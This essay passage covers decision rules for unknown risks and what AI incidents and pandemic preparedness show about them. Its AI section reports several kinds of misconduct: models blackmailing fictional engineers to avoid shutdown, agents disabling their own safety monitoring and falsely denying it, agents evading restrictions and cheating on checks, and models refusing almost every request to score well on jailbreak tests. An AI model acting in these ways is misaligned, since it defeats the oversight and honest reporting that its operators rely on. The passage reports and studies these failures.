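In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped from England to Australia. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. The case illustrates why Bostrom and colleagues think the unilateralist's curse is worse when people can't reverse an action.

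Sharing information helps, but people may still disagree afterwards, so they can also demand better evidence before acting alone. If true values and the errors in people's estimates both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each person should act only when her estimate exceeds 0.54 if two people could act, and 1 if four could. A cruder solution is for the group to let one member decide, even if it chooses her arbitrarily, such as by height. She may be wrong, but she is no more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic.

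The same model can also produce too much caution. If every country has to ratify a treaty before it takes effect, the most pessimistic country decides, and a good treaty may fail. A company that needs 12 departments to approve an unusual safety project has the same problem.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action has more often helped than harmed. Its examples include Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It quotes Bostrom and his co-authors, who concede that it is "not at all clear" that conformity would have had good effects historically. They say people have often faced strong pressure not to act alone, so the curse may have brought the number of unilateral acts closer to the right level.

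This is a good objection to a general rule of conformity. But several of the famous dissenters didn't share the aims of the institutions they defied, and the model applies to people who agree on what would be good and disagree only on whether a project would achieve it. One reader suggested that people should think unilaterally and act multilaterally, which seems about right for AI. A researcher doesn't need anyone's permission to work on a strange theory. But a company about to publish dangerous weights should ask why every other company with similar weights has decided not to.

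### Smaller steps

Economists have their own advice for people who don't trust their models. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied governments that are unsure how strongly their policies will work. Suppose a government wants to close a gap $g$ between the economy and its target. Each unit of policy closes $a$ units of the gap on average, with a standard deviation of $s$. If the government minimises the expected square of its miss, and the policy's strength is unrelated to other shocks, it should choose

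$$\text{dose}=\frac{a\,g}{a^2+s^2}.$$

If $a$ is 1 and $s$ is 0.5, the government should use 80 per cent of the dose it would use if it were certain of the effect. It accepts a small expected shortfall because a larger dose would also make the outcome more uncertain.

The size of outside shocks doesn't appear in the formula. If the government is sure of its policy's effect but unsure what the rest of the economy will do, it should use the full dose. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000) explains that models used by policymakers had long considered only uncertainty about the rest of the economy, and so gave no reason for caution. Likewise, in AI, not knowing what a proposed law would do is a much stronger reason to take small steps than not knowing when dangerous systems will arrive.

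*The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) reports that the economist Alan Blinder, commenting as a central banker, called Brainard's principle "extremely wise" but admitted that it isn't robust. The principle can reverse if a policy tends to work best when things are going worst, because using more of it then offsets some of the bad luck. In the paper's own model, allowing for uncertainty about the economy made the best policy more active for most kinds of shock, though the difference was small compared with how cautious most central banks already were.

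The advice also depends on penalising the squared miss, which makes overshooting as bad as undershooting. Suppose the gap is 2 units and the government gets nothing unless it closes the whole gap. Brainard's dose of 1.6 would have a 31 per cent chance of success, compared with 50 per cent for a dose of 2 and 84 per cent for a dose of 4. The government is as uncertain as before, but the threshold makes a larger dose better. Whether an AI policy should be bold or gradual therefore depends heavily on whether too much of it does harm, as it easily could with a law that lets one agency shut down any AI system.

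The government in Brainard's analysis knows what kinds of effect its policy can have and is unsure only of their size. People who think the right hypothesis is missing worry about effects that their model doesn't include.

### Precaution with a way back

Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, deal with unlisted effects more directly. Their decision-maker is considering a project that looks beneficial, but she hasn't thought of a hazard that could make it turn out very badly. In standard logics of belief, she can't believe that she is unaware of something, as Grant and Quiggin (2013) explain in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*. But she can remember that similar projects have surprised her before, and infer that this one might too.

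If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of only the known risks will make unfamiliar projects look better than they are. Grant and Quiggin propose a strong form of precaution to correct this. When there is a secure option, meaning one whose results don't depend on unlisted possibilities, people should reject any alternative open to unfavourable surprises.

The strong form is sometimes too cautious. It even forbids paying for a study of the hazard, because the study could reveal a reason to cancel the project, and the decision-maker would then have been better off not paying for the study. Grant and Quiggin therefore suggest a modified form, which also allows plans with a fallback that limits the loss.

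Suppose a project is worth 10, a study costs 2, and 30 per cent of similar projects have a hidden hazard that would cost 50. Rejecting every project gives 0. Approving every project without a study gives an average of $10-0.3\times50=-5$ per project. If a study always reveals the hazard, studying first and approving only the clean projects gives an average of $0.7\times10-2=5$. Grant and Quiggin prove that the modified form beats the strong form whenever an unfavourable surprise has a probability below one half, provided that the plan has a suitable fallback and that ignoring surprises would do worse on average than the secure option.

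Precaution is sometimes the worse choice. If the hidden hazard caused a loss of only 10, approving everything would give 7, which is better than paying for studies. The decision-maker can't do this calculation in advance because she doesn't know what the hazard is, so she has to rely on how badly similar decisions have turned out. For advanced AI, there are few such decisions. With small research grants, which lose little when they fail, surprises seem to be more often pleasant, so Grant and Quiggin's reasoning gives little support to caution there.

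The rule also depends on having a secure option. Grant and Quiggin concede that without one, every choice might break the rule, as critics of the precautionary principle have long complained. A company that cancels an AI project can usually return to roughly where it was. Humanity may not have that option if other companies or countries continue, and stopping everyone would itself be an unfamiliar project with its own surprises. This makes the rule much better suited to deciding whether to release one model than to deciding what the world should do about AI.

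Allowing for unlisted hazards also makes it harder to gamble with other people's losses. In the version of Grant and Quiggin's model with a regulator, a company keeps the benefits of a project while society bears any damage. The company has no reason to commission a study if the regulator ignores unlisted hazards, because a study costs money and might lead to a rejection. But it will often pay for one if the regulator rejects every project that lacks a study.

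### Agents that defer to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealised AI agent that is wary of anything new. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world and updates them by Bayes' rule. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, such as 95 per cent, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. It can also let a mentor, perhaps a human, choose its next action. It is more likely to defer when the mentor seems able to do much better than its own cautious plan.

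Suppose the agent's models include the true one and another that matches the truth exactly until somebody presses a certain button, after which the agent gets no reward again. Until somebody presses the button, no observation can make the second model less likely relative to the first. If the models the agent considers cover enough of its belief, they include the second one, and the agent sees that pressing the button could be worth nothing. It therefore does something else or asks the mentor. The same reasoning applies to a very large class of events that have never happened before, so the agent doesn't need a list of disasters.

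Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. They also prove a lower limit on the probability that the agent never causes a given new event on its own. If its starting probability for the true model is $w$, its starting probability for the disaster model is $c$ times that, and it covers a share $\beta$ of its belief, this probability is at least

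$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

For example, if $w$ is 1 per cent and $c$ is 0.1, the agent must cover 99.999 per cent of its belief to guarantee 99 per cent safety. An agent that pessimistic might depend on its mentor for a long time, and Cohen and Hutter give no bound on that time.

The paper's "unknown unknowns" are disasters that the designers can't describe. The proofs still assume that the agent's list of models includes the true model of the world. That assumption might be reasonable if the list is large enough, but then no computer could run the agent exactly. The proofs also don't rule out disasters that the mentor would cause. The agent avoids unprecedented good events as readily as bad ones, unless the mentor causes them first. This caution might be acceptable in one AI system with a careful human supervisor, but it would be a poor rule for a research field that needs an idea nobody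 has had.

### Guarding against the worst case

Vanessa Kosoy's theory of infra-Bayesianism drops the assumption that the true model is among the agent's hypotheses. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Kosoy, explains that an agent that can't describe the whole world may still learn some of its properties. For example, it might learn that every second digit in a sequence is 0 without being able to predict the others. Each hypothesis covers every world with a particular property, and the agent chooses the plan with the best guaranteed result, as though an opponent called Murphy had picked the worst of those worlds.

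This is a weaker requirement than having the true model, but missing hypotheses are still a problem because the list must include at least one useful property of the real world.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent of this kind. In one experiment, it repeatedly chose between two levers. One gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In risky worlds, each pull of the better lever also had some chance of losing the agent 1,000 units. The researchers compared the agent with an ordinary Bayesian one that initially put the probability of a risky world at 1 per cent.

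When 99 per cent of worlds were in fact risky, the Bayesian agent suffered a catastrophe in 65 per cent of runs and the infra-Bayesian agent in 4 per cent. A Bayesian agent with the right starting belief did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led it to miss much more reward. Regret is the reward an agent missed compared with the best possible strategy, and its median was 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent and 0.4 for the Bayesian one.

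In the mostly risky worlds, the corresponding medians were 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent and about 610 for the Bayesian agent with the wrong belief. If we treat these medians as typical losses, the cautious infra-Bayesian agent has the lower expected loss when more than about 6 per cent of worlds are risky. That makes a good case for caution when catastrophes are very damaging. But both agents had the trap among their hypotheses from the start, so the experiment tested what happens when an agent badly underestimates a known danger. An agent that had never considered the trap might have pulled the better lever as readily as the Bayesian one did.

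Worst-case rules also can't rank actions when every available one leads to extinction in some scenario that the agent takes seriously, because the worst case is then the same for all of them. Cohen and Hutter's agent asks its mentor when this happens. Humanity has no mentor, so anyone who thinks its position is that bad has to go back to estimating how likely each action is to succeed, and may then have good reason to gamble.

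## What AI's own surprises show

To estimate which measures are likely to work, we need to know what share of the risk is missing from the list and how much measures built for known dangers would reduce that share. The earlier calculations assumed both figures. AI companies have now had enough unpleasant surprises to give some evidence about them.

### Arguments that the list is incomplete

Scientists who tried in 1930 to list the greatest dangers of the next hundred years would have missed most of the ones that worry people today. Physicists discovered nuclear fission only in 1938, and nobody realised that a nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter until almost 40 years after 1945. The most recently discovered dangers also look the largest. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of a catastrophe that permanently ruins humanity's prospects within a century at about 1 in a million from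 an asteroid or comet, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from AI with the wrong goals. If the trend continues, the worst danger may be one that nobody has discovered yet.

A less alarming explanation for the trend is that new dangers may look large mainly because we haven't had time to rule them out. Humanity has gone about 2,000 centuries without an asteroid wiping it out, which is a good reason to think such asteroids are rare, but we have no similar record for AI.

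Ord also put the risk from unforeseen dangers of human activity at 1 in 30, about 18 per cent of the total of his estimates. In the earlier comparison, an unlisted share of that size would favour general work over targeted work only if general work removed about 23 per cent of the unlisted risk while removing only 10 per cent of the listed risk. But Ord's figure is a rough judgement, and in 2015 Pamlin and Armstrong gave a similar catch-all category 1 in 1,000. Ord also treats AI with the wrong goals as a single entry, though it may go wrong in ways that nobody has described. Someone who counted those as unlisted would get a much larger unlisted share while agreeing with Ord about the total.

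Grossi's *What are the odds?* (2025) comments on a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne of four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people might ban AI research, AI's goals might keep it from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that would destroy us. If each has an even chance of failing once the previous ones have failed, the chance that AI destroys humanity is $0.5^4$, or 6.25 per cent. Adding "some other way of surviving", also with an even chance of failing, halves this to 3.125 per cent. But if that option turned out to contain four separate ways, each with an even chance of failing, the figure would be 0.39 per cent.

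Grossi therefore agrees with Shimony that the catch-all should get no number, and rejects even giving it a range. The lowest figure also assumes that the unknown ways of surviving don't tend to fail together. If all four failed whenever the first did, the chance of destruction would stay at about 3 per cent. Everything missing from this list is a way of surviving, like Yudkowsky's unknown miracle, so a list can be badly incomplete even if the future is no worse than it looks.

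Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, worry instead that analysts will overlook catastrophes. Someone testing a new drug knows that it might damage the liver and only has to find out how often it does. With the most advanced AI, they argue, analysts can't even write out the events that need probabilities, and tend to infer future dangers only from past ones. They take their remedy from terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. Carpenter and colleagues want teams to describe AI catastrophes in similar detail, and independent underwriters to estimate how likely and how costly each would be.

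Suppose one kind of accident causes a loss of 1 unit and happens once a year, while another causes a loss of 100, happens once in 20 years on average, and hasn't happened yet. Someone who looks only at past accidents expects to lose 1 unit a year. Once a writer thinks of the second kind, that estimate rises to 6. A third kind that nobody thinks of adds nothing to either estimate, however terrible it is. Imagining accidents can reduce the unimagined part of the risk, but it can't show how much is left.

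### Which recent failures people had foreseen

Someone can predict a failure in outline, and its details can still surprise everyone. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built to play chess would be dangerous because, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off and try to break into other machines. AI systems have since done things similar to both.

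In 2025 Anthropic described tests in which AI models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this. Nearly all the models' safety training had been ordinary chat. When a test gave them tools and a company's emails, they seem to have fallen back on patterns from earlier training text and continued the situation as a dramatic story. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude. The researchers think it most likely learned what to expect of such characters from science fiction.

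Omohundro's robot resists shutdown because it can't win at chess while switched off. The models' written reasoning often contained the same argument about their own goals, so Omohundro had foreseen the behaviour and the reasoning, but perhaps not the cause. If the researchers are right, stories about AI resisting shutdown may have helped cause the models' resistance.

In 2026 OpenAI's models hacked another company, Hugging Face, on their own. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI called it the first known autonomous AI cyberattack, something some observers had long feared. Earlier writers had come close to describing the specific form of this failure as well as its general kind.

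The same report describes two agents that weakened OpenAI's own safety monitoring in October. One had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and during a repair it took this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. The other was moving a program to a new system and removed its monitor to match a reference version, then falsely told the user it hadn't. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

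Researchers had worried for years that AI systems would escape oversight, though they usually imagined a system with something to hide. The false denial fits that picture better than the misread instruction does. OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents got round restrictions to finish their tasks. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi calls this "the most classic alignment failure of all".

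An odder case came to light in September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which people had edited only about 20 times in the previous decade. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had warned that AI systems might cause side effects their designers didn't want, a description that covers almost any accident.

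The best candidate for an AI failure that nobody had thought of came from an experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. They then asked the trained model questions unrelated to code. Some of its answers recommended that AI enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

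In another version of the examples, the user explained that the insecure code was for a security class. The effect then largely disappeared, so the model seems to have learned from the apparent bad intention and not just from the code. In a survey before publication, experts found the result highly unexpected. The survey is better evidence of a missing hypothesis than a search through old writing, where someone can nearly always find a vague warning that fits.

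| Surprise | Earlier writing on this kind of failure | Earlier writing on its form |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail to avoid shutdown, in tests (2025) | Clear | Partial, perhaps with the wrong cause |
| Broad misbehaviour after training on insecure code (2025) | Very general | None, to judge by the survey |
| Hack of Hugging Face (2026) | Clear | Close |
| Posts on a disused wiki (2026) | Very general | Apparently none |
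| Agents weakening their own monitoring (2026) | Clear | Partial |

A broad enough list of risks would have included all five surprises, but perhaps only one would count if the list also had to predict the form it took. Neither count shows whether the list was good enough to act on. Anthropic's staff knew the theory that AI systems might resist shutdown long before the blackmail tests, but their safety training did not cover models with tools. The gap was unfinished work on a danger they had already listed. This supports the case for targeted bets, because a threat can hurt a company that has already named it.

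The insecure code example supports general preparedness over targeted bets. A company worried about insecure code would naturally have checked the trained model's code for security flaws, but would have had no particular reason to ask the model about the future of humanity. General tests of the model's behaviour would have been much more useful than a better filter for security flaws.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate

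These five cases are a poor sample. Companies look hardest for the kinds of failure they have already listed, so they probably find a larger share of those than of others. Suppose half of 100 failures are of listed kinds, and a company finds 60 per cent of those but only 10 per cent of the rest. It will find 30 listed failures and 5 unlisted ones, so about 86 per cent of the failures it finds will be of listed kinds, compared with 50 per cent of all failures. Publication can distort the record the other way, because researchers and journalists are more likely to write about strange failures.

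Companies also choose which failures to publish. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the wiki incident, but only after outsiders had reconstructed the deleted pages. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*, the company thinks the AI field lacks standards for when and how to report such incidents. Without such standards, nobody can tell what fraction of failures were surprises or whether that fraction is rising.

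Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes a way to find more of the unlisted failures. She writes that some "unknown unknowns" appear only when people use a model in the real world, however much a company tests it first. In her method, a reasoning model studies how users respond to detect and diagnose problems. Nobody has to name the failure beforehand, so the method is a good example of general preparedness. But it depends on users reacting, and someone whose program now runs correctly may never notice that the agent removed a monitor.

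Unlisted failures may also be getting harder to see. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Staff who rely on written reasoning could therefore miss a new kind of misbehaviour, so Lindsey's team is putting more effort into methods that inspect a model's internals. If a company finds fewer surprises next year, the reason may only be that it has become worse at noticing them.

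### Training on the test and training on reasons

The argument for general preparedness depends on transfer, and researchers can measure something like it in a single AI model. Kutasov and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4 in three fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It took the harmful action in 22 per cent of runs on average.

The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar cases, so the team used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios like the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15 per cent.

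The researchers then generated new responses using extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its values, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still resisted temptation in every transcript, but it explained why more often. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much data.

Another set of training data contained no situations like those in the test. In each conversation, a user asked for advice on an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave a careful answer based on Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how the model should behave and why. Training on 3 million tokens (fragments of text) of these conversations worked as well on the test as training on 85 million tokens of the earlier kind. The quality of the answers mattered most. When the researchers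 did not have Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19 per cent.

How the models differ outside the test matters more for the argument about transfer. Anthropic's automated audit covers a much wider range of misbehaviour. On an older version of it, the model trained to give advice did best overall, while training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour. Similarly, training on cases like the test reduced the blackmail rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations the model still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

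Training on the test can therefore leave a company worse off than it looks. Before the training, the blackmail test was a sign of a wider problem with the model. Afterwards, most of that problem remained, but the test no longer revealed it.

Two other broad measures helped. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI characters behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories weren't about blackmail. In another, they added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour on the three tests improved slightly faster.

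This looks like a success for general preparedness, but the researchers needed a narrow test to tell which broad measure worked. Without it, they might not have noticed that the revised advice brought the rate to about 1 per cent while the unrevised advice left it at 19. They also don't expect the broad measures to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards when its training encourages that.

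Seven months later, Lindsey was more pessimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues report the best of many methods they tried, and most of their attempts to train on the test had the weakness Lindsey describes. Anyone who plans to rely on transfer should probably expect it to be poor unless there is evidence that it will be better.

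### Ten failures with good tests

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) show in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* how well targeted work can do when people can measure the problem. They chose ten well-known failures, including deception, obedience to malicious instructions hidden in a document, and sycophancy, in which a model gives way to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a small open model, and checked the model's scores on several tests.

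The best methods closed between 26 per cent (for sycophancy) and 96 per cent (for exploiting flawed rewards) of the gap to a perfect score, with 82 per cent for deception. The researchers also hid one test for each failure from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The result depended on using several tests for each failure. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of their scores, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 53 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so doing very well on some tests can't make up for making no progress on another.

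Chen and colleagues then let a team of agents optimise against a single test of hidden malicious instructions. The winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, it closed 2.0 per cent of the gap on one and −11.9 per cent on the other, where the model got worse.

This weakens the case for targeted bets based on good feedback. A company with only the first test would think it had removed 71 per cent of the problem, but the average over all three tests is about 20 per cent. In the earlier comparison, general preparedness removed 7.5 per cent of all risk when half of that risk was unlisted. If we treat the test results as reductions in risk, the company would prefer targeted work for any threat that made up more than about 11 per cent of the total, when the correct threshold would be about 37 per cent.

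A model can also score very well on single tests of jailbreaks by refusing almost everything. Some of the methods the researchers rejected left the model answering only 6 per cent of harmless requests. The researchers caught this because they had thought to measure it, but a side effect that nobody measured could have passed as an improvement in safety.

In a small surprise, some agents cheated in a way that the rules of the initial check didn't cover. Before each run, a monitor checked that a method didn't copy from the tests or from a stronger model. When the researchers later had AI monitors search the full records for cheating, they confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a better score by chance. The general search was useful because it didn't depend on the initial check's rules, though it was still looking for cheating,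 a danger the researchers had named.

Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a limit of their approach, since an agent has nothing to optimise without a test. We can therefore learn a great deal from their results about how quickly people might fix a failure once they have described it, but very little about how they would come to describe it.

### Whether unusual ideas did better

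The study also bears on high-variance strategies, which need separate evidence. In two extra experiments, agents could try only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. For power seeking, the winning method did much better in an independent audit than the winner of the ordinary search. For sycophancy, the winning method did worse than the ordinary winner and barely better than no training. Two results can't establish that unusual ideas have a wider spread of outcomes, but Pace would have expected one large gain and one disappointment.

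Starting from more varied ideas didn't help. On jailbreaks, the researchers compared teams whose five agents each got a different idea from a human expert, teams that shared one human idea, and teams that had none. The teams with five ideas explored more widely at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods and they did no better in the end. The agents could see one another's scores and soon settled on similar methods. A funder who wants variety may have to stop people from copying the early leader.

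The best automated method also beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which experienced researchers had proposed one. Chen and colleagues warn that the comparison was unequal, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy results, so luck had raised it somewhat.

Each failure in these experiments took only half an hour on one chip, and tests identified the attempts that succeeded. A search for ideas about a danger that nobody has described would have no such tests.

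### From one model to a whole field

Results on training one model can directly help a company decide how to train its next. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on the audit, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. So the methods aren't limited to tiny models, although the researchers didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

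It is much harder to draw conclusions from these studies about how a foundation should divide its money between an emergency team and a filter for virology questions. The tests were hidden only from the model or the agents. The researchers knew what they were measuring, and they usually chose tests because they resembled the original failure. The results therefore show transfer from one known danger to another, and transfer to a danger that nobody has thought of could easily be lower.

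Transfer also happens for different reasons in a model than in the AI safety field. All of a model's behaviour comes from the same weights, so training it to give good advice can change what it does with a company's emails, just as training it on insecure code can change its answers about humanity. The field consists of separate people and organisations. If one of them gets better at stopping bioweapons, nothing automatically changes in a court or a power company. Any transfer has to come from things they share, such as staff, money or a way of raising the alarm.

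The warning about single tests probably applies to people too. A government that practised the same AI emergency every year could get very good at that exercise and grow more confident without being much better prepared. Several different exercises would be a better check. A company could also have outsiders introduce a failure that its safety staff had never discussed, and record whether they noticed it, how long they took, and whether anyone had the authority to act.

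## Whether general preparation worked when surprises came outside AI

The COVID-19 pandemic was something like an unannounced exercise for governments. One country had ranked influenza as its gravest civil emergency for 15 years, but in 2020 it faced a coronavirus instead. Many other countries faced the same virus within a few months, and they had prepared to very different degrees.

### Ready for influenza

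In 2019 the United Kingdom had a reputation as one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic, and the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, ranked it second in the world. After Covid-19, a public inquiry chaired by Heather Hallett, a retired judge, examined the country's preparations. Its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

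The government's risk assessment for 2019 had two worst-case scenarios for infectious disease. In one, a new influenza virus made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people. In the other, a new disease that wasn't influenza made 2,000 people ill and killed 200. Officials had based the second on SARS, a coronavirus that caused outbreaks in 2002 and 2003. By June 2023 Covid-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK, over 1,000 times as many as in the second scenario but a little over a quarter as many as in the first.

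The number of UK Covid deaths was within the range that officials had planned for, although it would have been higher without lockdowns and vaccines. Officials even had a slogan for the idea that preparing for one threat prepares you for others, "ready for flu, ready for anything". The problem was that the UK's pandemic strategy, written in 2011, assumed a new virus would spread whatever anyone did. It aimed to cope with between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, and it encouraged healthy people to carry on with their normal lives.

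A separate programme for rare and dangerous infections covered contact tracing and patient isolation. Its new treatment centres in England routinely provided eight beds for airborne infections. Nobody had a way to trace contacts and isolate patients when there were thousands of them. When Covid-19 arrived, the government soon abandoned the strategy and improvised a lockdown.

Hallett argued that SARS and MERS, another coronavirus, identified in 2012, had already shown what this family of viruses could do. She therefore rejected the claim, made by some witnesses to the inquiry, that the pandemic had been a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen. In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) had both diseases on its list of research priorities, and it added "Disease X", an infection nobody yet knew about. Disease X described no particular danger, but the coronavirus entry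 did, and British officials still had no pandemic-scale scenario for a coronavirus. The UK's failure is therefore better evidence that people neglect dangers they have already listed than that they list too few.

The UK case is also poor evidence about whether a good influenza plan would have helped against Covid-19, because the UK didn't have one. Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 simulation of an influenza pandemic, showed that the country's plans weren't sufficient for a severe one. By June 2020 the government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. The board responsible for following them up hadn't met between November 2018 and November 2019. Matt Hancock, who was health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that failing to plan for prevention was a much bigger mistake than planning for the wrong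 virus. If he was right, the UK would have done badly in a severe influenza pandemic too.

### What South Korea and Taiwan had ready

British officials had also rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak. In February 2016 they held Exercise Alice, which simulated 50 cases of MERS in England, with about 650 contacts to follow up. Participants asked how South Korea had dealt with MERS the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a briefing on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation, but the health department completed neither of those two.

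South Korea had meanwhile built a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly expand testing, and had added hospital beds for isolation. Taiwan made similar preparations after SARS. Hallett describes how both found early Covid-19 cases quickly and isolated people who might spread the virus.

These preparations were made for a named threat, and they worked partly because the next threat was a close relative. But the laboratories and contact tracers could have helped against many other infections, though probably less against influenza, which passes from one person to the next so fast that tracers have little time. The comparison with Britain can't isolate the effect of preparation, because Taiwan is an island that restricted travel early and people in both places remembered a recent epidemic.

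Christopher Wormald, the most senior civil servant in Britain's health department, told the inquiry, "we were overreliant on plans, period". He now wants flexible capabilities that people can combine once they know what disease they face. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, also thought it impossible to have a specific response ready for every eventuality.

One such capability is spare room in hospitals, which is part of what Wildavsky meant by resilience. The health service usually ran at full capacity in winter. A hospital with 95 patients and 100 beds has five beds free. With 112 beds, it would have 17 free. The 12 per cent increase in beds would look like waste in an ordinary year, but it would let the hospital take more than three times as many extra patients, provided it also had the staff.

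Research can be cheaper to prepare. Scientists design "hibernated" studies in advance so that they can start them as soon as an outbreak begins. Between 2009 and January 2020, the UK committed about £3.8 million to nine of these studies. The government expects to have spent more than £376 billion because of Covid-19, about 100,000 times as much. But officials had to create from scratch the national survey that tracked how many people were infected.

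This is a good argument for preparing more studies, but it relies on hindsight. The inquiry asked what would have helped against the disease that came, and an inquiry into a month-long electricity grid failure would have recommended different purchases. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning office, said it didn't have the capacity to plan for several pandemic scenarios, let alone for everything. Hallett accepted that nobody could reasonably expect a country to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on the scale of Covid-19.

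### Whether better-prepared countries had fewer deaths

One country's failure is too little evidence to judge whether preparation usually works. The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, a few months before the pandemic, so researchers could compare its scores with what happened next. The index measures capacities such as laboratories, surveillance and emergency planning, so this comparison is one of the closest available tests of general preparedness.

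The first results came from *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, which compared deaths per million up to July 2020 with the index and with a second set of scores, from reviews that the WHO organises. The two sets of scores agreed well with each other, but their correlations with deaths were only 0.31 and 0.37, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These weak correlations were also in the wrong direction, as countries that had seemed better prepared tended to have more deaths.

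Preparation could work and still look harmful. Suppose a virus kills 5 per cent of infected people over 65 and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. A well-prepared country limits infection to 10 per cent of its population, while a badly prepared one lets it reach 20 per cent. A fifth of the people in the first country are over 65, compared with a twentieth in the second. The first country records 90 per cent of its deaths from the virus, and the second records 30 per cent. If infection is equally common at all ages, the first country reports about 97 deaths per 100,000 people and the second about 21.

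| Deaths per million | Well-prepared country | Badly prepared country |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 972 | 207 |
| All deaths | 1,080 | 690 |
| All deaths, if both had the first country's mix of ages | 1,080 | 2,160 |

Based on reported deaths, the well-prepared country appears to have done nearly five times worse than the other. Including unreported deaths reduces that to about 1.6 times. After we also adjust for age, its death rate is half the other country's, which is the true effect of halving infections.

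The adjustment for age is necessary because richer countries tend to have both older populations and better laboratories, so age is correlated with preparation. Under-reporting is more awkward because preparation itself affects it. A country that tests more people and keeps better records will find more of its Covid-19 deaths, so it will look worse than it should if the comparison doesn't adjust for under-reporting.

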